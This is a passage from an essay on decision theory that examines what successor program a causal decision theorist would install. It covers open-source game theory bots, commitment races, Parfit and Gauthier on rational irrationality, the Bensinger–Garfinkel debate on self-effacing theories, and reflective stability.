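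But two programs that always defect are also stable, since nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. Suppose instead that both parents install a program that defects against anything except an exact copy of itself. Against a copy, it always cooperates as player one and cooperates with a 60% chance as player two. Player one then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and player two gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Player one gets less than player two, but would get at most 1 by installing any other program. The same reasoning works for any chance above 50%, so there is a range of stable outcomes, and the program that both parents install is different in each.

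The best program for each parent depends on what it expects the other to install. Given a parent's beliefs, one successor may still be best under the definition. But each parent could know that the other is a rational follower of CDT with the same payoffs and still not know which program to expect. We therefore can't identify a single successor of CDT from this information either.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because two versions that differ by one irrelevant character will defect against each other. A program called FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and this again follows from Löb's theorem. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of φ, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The theory can prove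 this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers a more realistic version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of it cooperate once that length is great enough.

FairBot isn't the best program against every opponent. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. PrudentBot, another program that Arbital describes, defects against that opponent but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. But another opponent might cooperate only with programs that don't defect against unconditional cooperators. Against that opponent, FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 1. Which of the two a parent should install depends on which opponents it thinks are more common.

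Timing also makes the successor's behaviour hard to predict. In the ultimatum game, either player can take nearly all of the $10 if the other treats that player's policy as fixed, so each parent has a reason to install its program first. Decision theorists call this a commitment race. If the proposer rushes to install a program that never offers more than $1, and the responder rushes to install one that rejects anything below $9, neither gets anything.

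A parent in such a race may even want to commit itself before it has thought much about its rival. If it thinks for longer, it may work out that the rival has already committed, and then by its own calculation it should give in. How long the parent deliberates therefore depends on how long it expects the rival to deliberate, and a program it chooses in a hurry may work poorly for other purposes. To predict the successor, an observer would have to know when each parent stopped thinking as well as what each believed.

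Arbital suggests a way for followers of LDT to avoid the worst outcome. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least that much and sometimes accepts less. It accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. Small disagreements about what is fair then reduce both sides' expected payoffs a little instead of leaving both with nothing. The proposal is informal, though, and Arbital describes deriving a fair division from first principles as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, two followers of the same theory could still build successors that disagree about what is fair.

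### How much of the difficulty is special to successors

Many of these difficulties also affect ordinary choices. A general choosing between two routes may need to know what the enemy expects her to do, and there may be several stable patterns of attack and defence. People get into commitment races without rewriting themselves, for example when two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Even the Löbian obstacle can arise for an agent that never builds a successor. If the agent reasons by proof and puts off a decision, it has to rely on proofs its later self will find.

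A choice of successor is harder to predict than a choice of act for two reasons. First, a program fixes the agent's responses to every situation at once, including how those responses affect each other, whereas an agent choosing an act can deal with one situation and leave the rest for later. Second, rewards for deciding in a particular way can influence the choice of a program even when they cannot influence a single act. In the Alphabetical Box, an agent that can only choose between the boxes cannot meet the superintelligence's demand, so the threat gives it no reason to prefer either box. If it can choose its own decision procedure, it can meet almost any such demand, so an observer has to consider every demand the agent might expect.

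Someone who trusts X might be content to let X choose its successor, as Paul Christiano suggested in reply to Garrabrant, but they can trust the choice without being able to predict it. How predictable the successor is depends heavily on the setting. If the parent expects only predictors who respond to behaviour, knows when each will scan it, and has no rivals choosing programs of their own, an observer can usually work out the successor in a few lines using Arbital's 7am rule. But if the parent expects to bargain with other agents that can also rewrite themselves, an observer who knows only that the parent follows CDT can't tell whether its successor will cooperate.

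## Whether the reasons for a theory support its successor

An observer who could predict exactly what son of X would do might still see no reason to decide as it does. Garrabrant's complaint that the successor is unmotivated started from its lack of a name of its own, but a more general argument lies behind it:

1. The case for X is a case for X's way of valuing acts.
2. The successor of X values acts in a different way.
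3. So the case for X is no case for the successor's way of choosing.

### What carries over to the successor

The most familiar argument for CDT is dominance, which concerns a single act at the moment of choice. At 9am, son of CDT faces a predictor who scanned it at 8am. Box B is already full or empty, so taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more either way, but the successor takes only Box B. The dominance argument implies that this choice is a mistake.

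Causal theorists also object that followers of EDT "manage the news", choosing acts because they would be good signs and not because they would do any good. This reason for preferring CDT does carry over to its successor. In the smoking lesion problem the successor smokes, as its parent would, because nothing the parent installed could affect the lesion. In Parfit's Hitchhiker it pays the driver because installing a program that pays caused the driver to give it a lift, which was worth $999,000 after the fare, and not because paying is a good sign. An unmodified follower of CDT that somehow reached town would count only the $1,000 that paying costs. Both agents calculate causal effects, but the successor counts those of the installation rather than those of the payment.

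So the second premise is true of CDT, though CDT and its successor differ less than that suggests. Reasons for caring about what one's choices cause support both of them, but reasons for counting only what one can still change support only CDT. Some successors may not value acts, since a CDT agent could build one that looks up its answers in a long table. Such a successor would have a pattern of behaviour but no way of valuing acts that an argument could support.

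Some philosophers judge a decision theory mainly by how well its followers do. The first premise is false for them, because their reason for liking a theory would also support any successor that did well. But this is an odd reason to accept CDT, whose followers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, and it favours LDT over son of CDT whenever a predictor relies on an old scan. The argument from weak motivation is most convincing for people who accept CDT because of dominance.

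### Trusting the parent's decision

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garrabrant that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its choice of a successor, and that anyone who doesn't is in trouble whether or not X replaces itself. He saw no more need to reason about son of X than about the agent's other decisions or the other ways it will modify itself.

Christiano agreed that thinking about son of X is unsatisfying, and concluded that we should just think about X. But he denied that this makes it a mistake to build an agent that follows X, and he wasn't sure Garrabrant had claimed it does. He accepted that starting with a poor decision theory would have some disadvantages, but thought other problems in building safe AI were much more pressing. He wanted critics to say what they need from an AI system that one using CDT wouldn't provide.

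He is right that a case for X is also a case for installing its successor. Installing a program is an act, so anyone who accepts X's way of valuing acts should accept how X values this one. If "a case for the successor's way of choosing" means a reason to adopt it, the conclusion of the argument from weak motivation is false. But someone can approve of a decision without approving of every choice it leads to. A patient who trusts her doctor's decision to sedate her needn't think she will reason well under sedation.

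Someone might also trust CDT with nearly all ordinary choices and doubt it only where other parties predict the agent. The choice of a successor often depends on those cases, as when a CDT agent turns down the patch in Retro Blackmail. This person would have a good reason to worry about which successor CDT would install, without distrusting CDT in general.

The other half of the dilemma leaves out large differences in how much trouble we would be in. In the example with one early-scan and one late-scan problem, an agent that keeps CDT collects $2,000, its successor collects $1,001,000, and a follower of LDT collects $2,000,000. A critic who thinks LDT is correct should be pleased that the CDT agent replaces itself, since this halves the shortfall relative to LDT. But unlike a single bad act, a bad choice of successor affects every later decision, and the successor has no reason to reverse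 it.

### Rational irrationality

Long before anyone wrote about son of CDT, philosophers argued about whether a good reason to become a certain kind of agent is also a good reason to act as that agent acts. Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) argues that it isn't. Its main example is Schelling's Case, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may well kill the whole family to reduce the chance of being caught. The man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats are useless and that the man can't call the police, and will probably leave.

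Taking the drug is clearly rational. But until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks these acts are irrational, even though the man was right to put himself in the state that causes them.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interest gives people reason to act morally, even when a particular moral act is bad for them. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can realistically get from dealing with them. Once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser.

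Gauthier holds that an act's rationality depends on that of the disposition behind it. If he is right, a causal case for installing the successor is also a reason to think its choices are rational, and the argument from weak motivation fails. Taking one box at 9am would be rational because it was rational at 7am to become an agent that does so.

Gauthier objected that the man's crazy acts are good for him because they convince the robber. Parfit answers with a version of the story in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts then achieve nothing, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational. Newcomb's problem has the same structure once the scan is over, because leaving box A behind no longer affects what the predictor does.

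The example is persuasive in large part because the drug is crude. A parent that could write any program would install one that refused to open the safe but otherwise behaved sensibly, and it would have no reason to make its successor burn manuscripts. But the program would still have to refuse, and if the robber carried out his threat anyway, the children might die because of the refusal. Gauthier's view is therefore easier to accept for a carefully written successor than for a drugged man, but hard cases remain.

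#### When the disposition has to be useful

Gauthier's view also has a difficulty with timing, which Parfit illustrates with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit asks whether it is rational for the second to ignore this threat and die.

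Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view:

(A) It is rational for someone to act on a disposition if they acquired it because they reasonably believed it would make their life go better.

(B) It is rational if one still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better.

(C) It is rational if one has reason to believe that having the disposition is making one's life go better now.

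Gauthier first held (A) and accepted that the man should ignore the threat. He later moved to (B), which does not have this result, because the man can see that his disposition is about to kill him. Parfit then adds to the example that the disposition once saved the man's life and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so (B) again makes it rational to refuse the coconut and die minutes before he would have been free, and only (C) avoids this result.

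The table applies the three versions to these cases and to son of CDT in a late-scan problem.

| Act | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the fatal threat | Rational | No support | No support |
| Ignoring it when the disposition once saved one's life | Rational | Rational | No support |
| The drugged man's crazy acts while the robber is present | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Taking one box at 9am after an 8am scan | Rational | Rational | No support |

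The last row counts against this defense of the successor's choices. After 8am, the disposition to take one box brings no further benefit, and an agent that could lose it for a minute would leave with an extra $1,000. Parfit makes the same point about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but sometimes they could gain by breaking it later, secretly and swiftly. Gauthier would need (A) or (B) to call the successor's one-boxing rational, and both imply that it can be rational to die over a coconut.

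The successor's choice isn't rational just because its code makes any other choice impossible. Parfit rejects the same defense of a man who can't overcome his disposition to ignore threats. If what is rational depended on what an agent's dispositions make causally possible, a program could never choose irrationally, however badly someone had written it.

#### Whether the theory's recommendation is evidence

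In another argument, Gauthier began with the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He claimed that people would do better if they believed his theory instead. The self-interest theory therefore recommends believing his theory, and he concluded that his theory is true.

Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, what it recommends believing doesn't matter. Either way, its recommendation isn't evidence for Gauthier's theory.

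We can replace the self-interest theory with CDT and Gauthier's rule with the successor's. If CDT correctly describes which acts are rational, the successor's rule gives the wrong answer wherever the two disagree. If CDT is wrong, its recommendation to adopt that rule doesn't make the rule correct. This supports the argument from weak motivation on one reading of its conclusion. The successor's rule might still be right, but we would need other reasons to accept it. Christiano's dilemma can also be sound, because he asks whether to trust the replacement, while Kagan asks what to believe about rationality.

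Rewards alone can't make a belief about rationality true. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and concedes that these beliefs could be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally. Carlsmith makes much the same point about self-modification. With enough money at stake, almost any modification can be rational. If a predictor will pay millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, it may be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief will still be false.

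Carlsmith suggests that an argument from self-modification might still work if it considered only robust advantages, or only fair problems. Newcomb's problem seems fair. Arbital points out that the predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, including someone who always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The predictor doesn't care about the agent's beliefs or reasons. She differs in this from Gauthier's demon but resembles the robber, who cares only about whether the man would open the safe. So even in fair problems, there can be a good reason to become an agent that does something harmful.

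#### Acts that a policy requires

Gauthier argued most directly for approving of the acts themselves when he discussed nuclear deterrence. He supposed that it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate if attacked, because the intention might prevent the attack. The philosopher David Lewis agreed but denied that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

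According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention. The acts are unwelcome side effects, and someone can accept a policy without thinking its side effects good. This is persuasive for deterrence, where a successful policy never leads to retaliation, but less so for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Nobody who would take both boxes finds the million, so no policy could secure the million without one-boxing. A causal theorist can still reply that taking one box isn't a means to anything, because box B is already full.

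Gauthier also thought that people who considered retaliation irrational couldn't form the intention to retaliate, and so needed to change their view. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle that raises the same difficulty. Someone offers you a large sum for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. You will have no reason to drink tomorrow, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Some philosophers answer that drinking becomes rational because it was rational to intend to drink. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects both Gauthier's argument for this answer and another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

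An agent that can rewrite its code doesn't have this problem. It can still think that drinking the toxin is irrational and install a program that will drink it, much as the man in Schelling's Case takes a drug. Gauthier's view may help people who have to talk themselves into an intention, but an agent that builds its successor doesn't need it.

### What Rachel wishes for

Joyce's Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 and wishes she had been the type to refuse it, holds Parfit's position about Newcomb's problem. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends her by explaining that she wants the predictor to see in her a disposition to take one box, and so fill box B, and then wants to surprise everyone by taking both. She doesn't envy Irene's choice of one box. The essay adds that rewarding an irrational disposition doesn't make the acts that follow from it any more reasonable.

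Rachel therefore most wants $1,001,000, which a perfect predictor never allows. At 7am she can't install a program that looks like Irene's but acts like her own, so if she installs Irene's disposition, she also gets Irene's choice. She can consistently accept both for $999,000 more than she would otherwise get and still regard the choice as a drawback, just as someone can gladly buy a house without thinking that parting with the money is good in itself.

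Joyce then says that by the time Rachel chooses, she cannot change her type, so she has no reason to refuse the $1,000. Supporters of LDT reject this step. On Arbital's account, Rachel's type just is what her decision procedure outputs, and the procedure is still working that out as she deliberates. She takes both boxes only because she believes her type is beyond her control. If she can see herself as controlling her act, she might as well see herself as controlling what kind of chooser she is.

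Rachel can agree that her choice settles which type she turns out to have been, but deny that this gives her any control over the money. Arbital anticipates this objection and doesn't insist on the word "control". It asks why a procedure should ignore some of the things that depend on its output. Rachel's answer is that she cares about what she can bring about, which doesn't include a full box.

This reply defends Rachel against Irene, but it applies to son of CDT too, which also leaves the $1,000 behind when it can no longer bring about a full box. Rachel therefore has to regard the successor as an agent that she had excellent reason to become but that chooses wrongly at 9am.

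### Criteria and procedures

In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris took questions on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, in a post titled *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. In the comments, Rob Bensinger and Ben Garfinkel argued at length about whether CDT's replacing itself counts against it. Bensinger favoured functional decision theory, a member of the LDT family, and Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT.

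Garfinkel's main point was that "CDT" can mean either a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a decision rational, or a decision procedure, which an agent follows to reach decisions. Someone can hold that a decision is rational only if it has the best expected effects, and also hold that agents shouldn't decide by working out which decision that is. In Garfinkel's experience, philosophers who defend CDT are mostly defending the criterion, while people who work on AI safety are mostly thinking of the procedure. Few of these philosophers would advise anyone to build a machine that takes two boxes.

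On this account, son of CDT is by definition the procedure that the CDT criterion makes it rational to adopt, so there is nothing strange about it. Garfinkel added that most criteria philosophers have proposed imply that it can be rational to build an agent that sometimes behaves irrationally.

Bensinger doubted that the distinction did much to protect CDT. He said that he and his colleagues were also mainly interested in criteria, and discussed procedures because writing one down shows what a criterion implies. He considered it a serious fault that an agent following CDT has to abandon it even as a guide to which rule to follow.

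#### Don't Make Things Worse

Garfinkel defended the CDT criterion with the principle that it isn't rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. He called this "Don't Make Things Worse" and illustrated it with a version of Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he predicts that you will open it, and a bomb if he predicts that you won't. The predictor is wrong about once in a trillion times. You walk in and see a bomb. If you open the box you will die painfully, and if you leave you will go home to your family.

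Opening the box would be rational for a follower of UDT, as long as the policy of opening it was the best one in advance. Suppose someone who would refuse to set off the bomb gets nothing. The policy of opening the box then has the higher expected value for anyone who puts a price on their own life below about a billion billion dollars:

Open the box whatever it holds: about $1,000,000 − (value of life ÷ 1,000,000,000,000)

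Refuse to set off the bomb: $0

Garfinkel found it plainly irrational to open the box once you have seen the bomb. But he thought it quite rational to take a pill beforehand that would turn you into someone who would open it. He saw nothing very odd in the idea that it can be rational to commit to violating a principle of rationality later.

Bensinger answered with Abram Demski's remarks on MacAskill's original version. Demski compared someone who complains about finding the bomb to a gambler who accepted a bet at fantastically good odds, lost, and now says the bet looks foolish. Another commenter explained the conflict as a change in what the agent cares about. Before looking, you care about the cases in which you find the money as well as the one in which you find the bomb, but after looking you care only about the bomb. This commenter thought that UDT helps explain the problem, but that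 the case for it is less clear-cut if people's concerns naturally change in this way.

The gambling comparison shows why the policy is attractive in advance, which Garfinkel never denied, but it doesn't settle whether to open the box. A gambler who has lost must pay because the other party will collect, but the person looking at the bomb can walk out.

Bensinger's more effective argument was that a CDT agent would, if it could, abandon the principle that is supposed to justify CDT, Don't Make Things Worse, because a general policy of following it makes things worse. Son of CDT violates the principle whenever it takes one box after a scan, yet it still earns less than an agent that follows functional decision theory. Bensinger called it "in a sense the worst of both worlds". He asked why an agent that had already given up the principle shouldn't also give up the arbitrary starting date and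 switch to UDT.

The example with two Newcomb problems suggests that this charge is slightly unfair. An agent that keeps CDT never leaves box A behind, the successor does so once, and a follower of LDT does so twice. Their winnings rise in the same order, so the successor falls between the other two both in winnings and in how closely it follows the principle. It would be a bad compromise for someone who cared about only one of these, but it isn't worse than both alternatives on either.

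Bensinger also showed how arbitrary the starting date is with the example of a woman who becomes a son-of-CDT agent at 20. She coordinates her vote with friends whose thinking grew similar to hers the following summer, but not with people she resembles because they grew up together. Garfinkel replied that she wouldn't take the friends' votes into account either, because modifying herself doesn't cause them to vote differently. If her new way of thinking influenced her friends that summer, their votes are partly an effect of the change, and the successor does take them into account. If they all just read the same books, Garfinkel is right. In either case son-of-CDT's rule is less natural than Bensinger's own, although Garfinkel didn't think the elegance of a recommended procedure is much evidence of whether the criterion is correct.

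#### The missing step

Garfinkel tried to write out Bensinger's objection in full. The CDT criterion makes it rational to commit to a successor that sometimes makes decisions that definitely make things worse. If Don't Make Things Worse is true, some of the successor's decisions are irrational. But concluding that the CDT criterion is false requires another premise, which Garfinkel called "No Self-Effacement": if a criterion makes it rational to commit to a procedure, that procedure produces only rational decisions.

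This extra premise is the reverse of Parfit's view, and it can't be combined with Don't Make Things Worse. At 7am, before a perfect predictor's scan, declining to commit to taking one box would definitely leave the agent with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so Don't Make Things Worse rules out declining. If the agent commits, it will definitely give up $1,000 at 9am. No Self-Effacement implies that giving it up is rational, but Don't Make Things Worse implies that it isn't. Garfinkel kept Don't Make Things Worse because he found it far more intuitive, and admitted he had little else to appeal to.

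Bensinger said that his objection didn't need No Self-Effacement, because the successor gets less utility than a follower of functional decision theory. Garfinkel asked how he was measuring utility. The successor has the highest expected utility of any program when this is calculated causally at the time of the choice, since that is how the parent picked it. It does worse only when expected utility is calculated evidentially or logically, and a defender of CDT has no reason to accept either as the standard. Bensinger proposed comparing what agents actually receive on average. Garfinkel objected that people who take bad gambles and get lucky haven't chosen more rationally than people who take good ones and lose.

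The objection about luck isn't very strong, because Bensinger's measure averages over many trials. Rachel's objection to Irene is a more serious problem for it. The measure compares the average winnings of agents to whom the predictor gave different options, and the two sides disagree about whether that comparison tests rationality.

Another participant offered a more modest argument. The principle seems just as obvious in the form "a rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse", but this version is false if a rational person would have become son of CDT. People's intuitions probably aren't precise enough to favour the version about decisions over the one about persons, so they shouldn't count fully in CDT's favour. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition was about decisions. This may be true of him, and many people who have thought about Newcomb's problem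 for years could say the same. But for someone who has just learned of the principle and finds it obvious, the argument seems to weaken the case for CDT a little.

### Self-effacing theories elsewhere

A theory is self-effacing if it implies that its followers should stop following it, and moral philosophers have long discussed whether this is a fault. The usual example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Working out the consequences of every act takes time, and people often distrust anyone who reasons this way, so utilitarians may do more good by following simple rules. Garfinkel pointed out that few philosophers consider this a refutation. He quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on consequentialism, according to which a criterion can be self-effacing "without being self-refuting", and he saw no reason to be stricter with decision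 theories.

The comparison with utilitarianism is weak for the simple rules that utilitarians often recommend because people are slow, biased and forgetful. A perfect calculator wouldn't need those rules, but CDT recommends a successor even to an agent that can work out the consequences of everything. The comparison is much closer for promises. If a perfect calculator were known to break promises whenever this did the most good, nobody would rely on its promises, for the same reason that a predictor leaves box B empty for a known two-boxer.

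The self-interest theory that Parfit defends against Gauthier is closer still. Parfit notes that people who can change their dispositions can't always act rationally by this theory's standard. If they acquire the most useful dispositions, some of their later acts will be bad for them. If they always do what is best for them at the time, they must have failed to acquire those dispositions, and that failure was irrational. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor at 8am is in the same position, because if it installs a one-boxer at 7am, it can't take both boxes at 9am. Parfit thinks the self-interest theory handles this well enough, because it still implies that the best course overall is to acquire the dispositions and accept the bad acts. At 7am, CDT likewise recommends installing the one-boxer and accepting its later choice.

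Defenders of CDT can therefore accept that their theory is self-effacing without contradicting themselves. But the support they can offer for son of CDT is limited, because a reason to install a procedure depends on who is installing it. Garfinkel gives the case of an engineer who accepts the CDT criterion and builds two identical AI systems that will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. She wants both to do well, so she gives them a procedure that cooperates, and with the usual payoffs each gets 2 instead of 1. If she instead lets the systems choose their procedures after she creates them, and each follows CDT, each will install a procedure that defects, because its choice has no effect on its twin's. The same criterion leads to both procedures. Likewise, an agent that has never followed CDT has no reason to copy a program that treats 7am as special, because that time mattered only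 to the parent that installed the program then.

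## Reflective stability as a test of decision theories

Defenders of CDT can accept that their theory tells its followers to stop following it, but many critics want a theory that its followers would keep. They call such a theory reflectively stable. In terms of the earlier definition, X is reflectively stable over a class of problems if an agent that follows X, and expects only problems in that class, rates keeping X at least as highly as installing any other program:

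V_X(keep X at t) ≥ V_X(install d at t), for every program d in D

If X is reflectively stable, it is its own best successor, or ties for best. A tie is enough because an indifferent agent has no reason to change. The values being compared both come from X, so the test involves no outside standard of rational choice.

### Earlier and later selves

Dynamic consistency is a narrower idea, which economists have discussed since the 1950s. An agent is dynamically consistent if its earlier and later selves agree about what the later self should do. Yudkowsky illustrates a failure of this consistency with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, although this second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first.

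Suppose someone with these preferences plays a game in two stages. At noon she rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends unless it shows 34 or less. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 whether she gets the certain $2,400 or the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon she pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, she pays another penny to set it back, so she has spent two cents to leave the switch where it started.

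Arbital argues that CDT agents have the same fault. Its example is an agent that pays $100 to hire a gunman who will make it leave box A behind, then pays another $100 to send him away. If the predictor foresaw both payments, box B is empty and the agent ends up with $800. It would have had $1,000 if it had never hired the gunman, and $999,900 if it had let him stay. An LDT agent gets the full $1 million without hiring anyone.

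The chance to send him away has to come as a surprise. An agent that expected it would realise that hiring him was useless, and would keep its $100. It would avoid paying twice but lose its chance of the million.

According to Yudkowsky, every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively unstable, because its earlier self would like its later self to run a different procedure. But a reflectively unstable agent need not be dynamically inconsistent. In the Alphabetical Box, where a superintelligence demands that the agent choose by alphabetical order, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself, but its earlier and later selves agree on which box to take.

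### Whether any preference has reversed

Causal theorists deny that hiring the gunman is like paying to move the switch. Yudkowsky explains their reply using a game from Edward McClennen, a philosopher who studied choices over time. Row moves first, then Column, and each cell lists Row's payoff before Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
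| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. Row expects U and plays D, so each gets 2. If Column could visibly bind itself to No-U by giving up 0.2, Row would play No-D and Column would finish with 2.8. Column would bind itself to influence Row, not because it expects its own preferences to change. It would rather have 4 than 3 throughout.

The causal theorist says the same about Newcomb's problem, where deciding at 7am to take one box leads the predictor to fill box B, but deciding at 9am doesn't. An agent can therefore favour the early decision and reject the late one without reversing any preference.

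Yudkowsky answers that we should compare outcomes instead of effects. Suppose some agents decide on an act early and others late, but all perform it at the same time. If the early deciders end up no better off, then paying a fee to decide early is a sign of inconsistency. They do no better in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecasts both groups equally well and everyone who takes one box gets the million. They might do better in McClennen's game, since Row may respond only to a commitment it can see.

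A causal theorist will object that the late deciders receive the million without doing anything to bring it about. Yudkowsky replies by imagining an agent that considers the whole problem beforehand and has to choose a program. One program decides at 7am to take one box, and another decides the same at 9am. Both earn the same amount, so the agent should rate them equally, whether it now follows CDT or EDT.

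The test assumes that the agent doesn't value any decision procedure for its own sake. A causal agent too proud to change how it thinks for any bribe does value its own procedure. Yudkowsky accepts that such an agent is reflectively stable, "but only trivially so".

The reply also assumes that the agent compares the programs before the predictor gathers information. At that point, a follower of CDT can agree that both programs earn a million and that either is better than CDT. Few causal theorists dispute that this makes CDT reflectively unstable in this problem. But someone who still follows CDT at 9am can say that the comparison no longer applies, because nothing she does now will fill the box. We can call her inconsistent only if we judge a choice by what agents who make it receive, and she rejects that standard. Yudkowsky openly starts from it, describing himself as "prejudiced toward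 outcomes as the proper final criterion."

He offers some evidence that the measure fits ordinary intuitions. He asked four friends about Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Soda, neither of which they had heard of. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla ice cream, one of them after first saying chocolate. The three one-boxers gave the answers that followers of CDT and EDT would both want to commit to in advance. Four people is a very small sample, as he says, but their answers suggest that one-boxers aren't usually following EDT.

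### An agent that gains by being inconsistent

Wolfgang Schwarz, a two-boxer who regards the value of precommitment as uncontroversial, doubts that a rational agent has to be dynamically consistent. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he works through the Newcomb insurance problem from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't.

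| Combined choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent that makes these choices one at a time will bet that the forecast was right, since it nearly always is. Knowing it will bet this way, the agent can take one box and expect $125, or take two and expect $25. But either way, another combination pays exactly $50 more whatever the predictor expected. The fourth row pays more than the first, and the second pays more than the third. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for taking both boxes. If it is irrational to choose an act that is certain to be worse than another, the same should be true of a sequence of acts.

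Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like those of someone else. Two prisoners who both defect would have been better off if both had cooperated, but neither could bring this about alone. He defines dynamic consistency as the requirement that a plan is rational to choose as a whole if and only if each step is rational to carry out. His preferred version of CDT, which picks the best of the choices an agent could stably settle on, violates this requirement, but he doesn't think that is clearly a flaw.

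The figures give him some support. Suppose the predictor foresees everything the agent does. An agent that chooses one step at a time takes one box, bets that the forecast was right and gets $125. If it could instead fix both choices together after the forecast, it couldn't settle on a plan, because another would always look better than the one it leaned towards. Schwarz calculates that it would end up evenly undecided about how many boxes to take, with an expected payoff of $75, which is $50 less than it gets by choosing step by step. The step-by-step agent would also have no reason to replace itself before the forecast, since no program could earn more than $125 from this predictor. In this problem, then, an agent can violate Schwarz's requirement and still be reflectively stable.

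His reply is less helpful in the original Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent that can rewrite itself does control its later choice. The reply explains how the 7am and 9am selves can each be reasonable, but the 7am self still has a reason to install a decision theory other than CDT.

### Theories that endorse themselves

Reflective stability can't be enough to make a decision theory correct. Arbital describes Alphabetical Decision Theory, the rule to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would choose it over Causal and Logical Decision Theory because its name comes first. The rule is simple and reflectively stable, but following it leads to terrible choices in most problems. Arbital compares this to maps that match each other but may still be wrong about the city.

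Even this endorsement depends on the wording of the options. If the choice is between "Keep the present theory" and "Adopt another", the alphabetizer adopts another. An instruction never to change, or an enormous liking for its present procedure, would be a better way to guarantee the agent's stability, but neither would make its other choices any wiser.

The successors of CDT and EDT are more serious examples, because an agent using either one would keep it under the conditions given earlier. Yudkowsky has remarked that decision theory has several fixed points, and that a self-improving CDT agent doesn't arrive at functional decision theory. So an agent that changes its theory until it no longer wants to change may end up with a different theory depending on which one it started with.

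A decision theory should not have to be stable on every possible problem. A powerful being could threaten to destroy an agent's species unless the agent stopped following its current theory, whatever that theory was. Yudkowsky says he would think badly of a theory whose followers refused to change in such a case. The alphabetizer might well refuse, since it ignores consequences. A theory that was stable on all problems would therefore probably be flawed, so the test is useful only for a restricted set of problems.

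### Which problems are fair

The test is usually restricted to fair problems, but an agent's doing badly in a problem doesn't show whether the problem is fair. Yudkowsky gives a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while the gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal agent with the gene chews gum and is still far more likely to die than someone without the gene who avoids it. She may wish she didn't have the gene, but chewing gum lowers her risk, so she has no reason to wish for a different decision theory.

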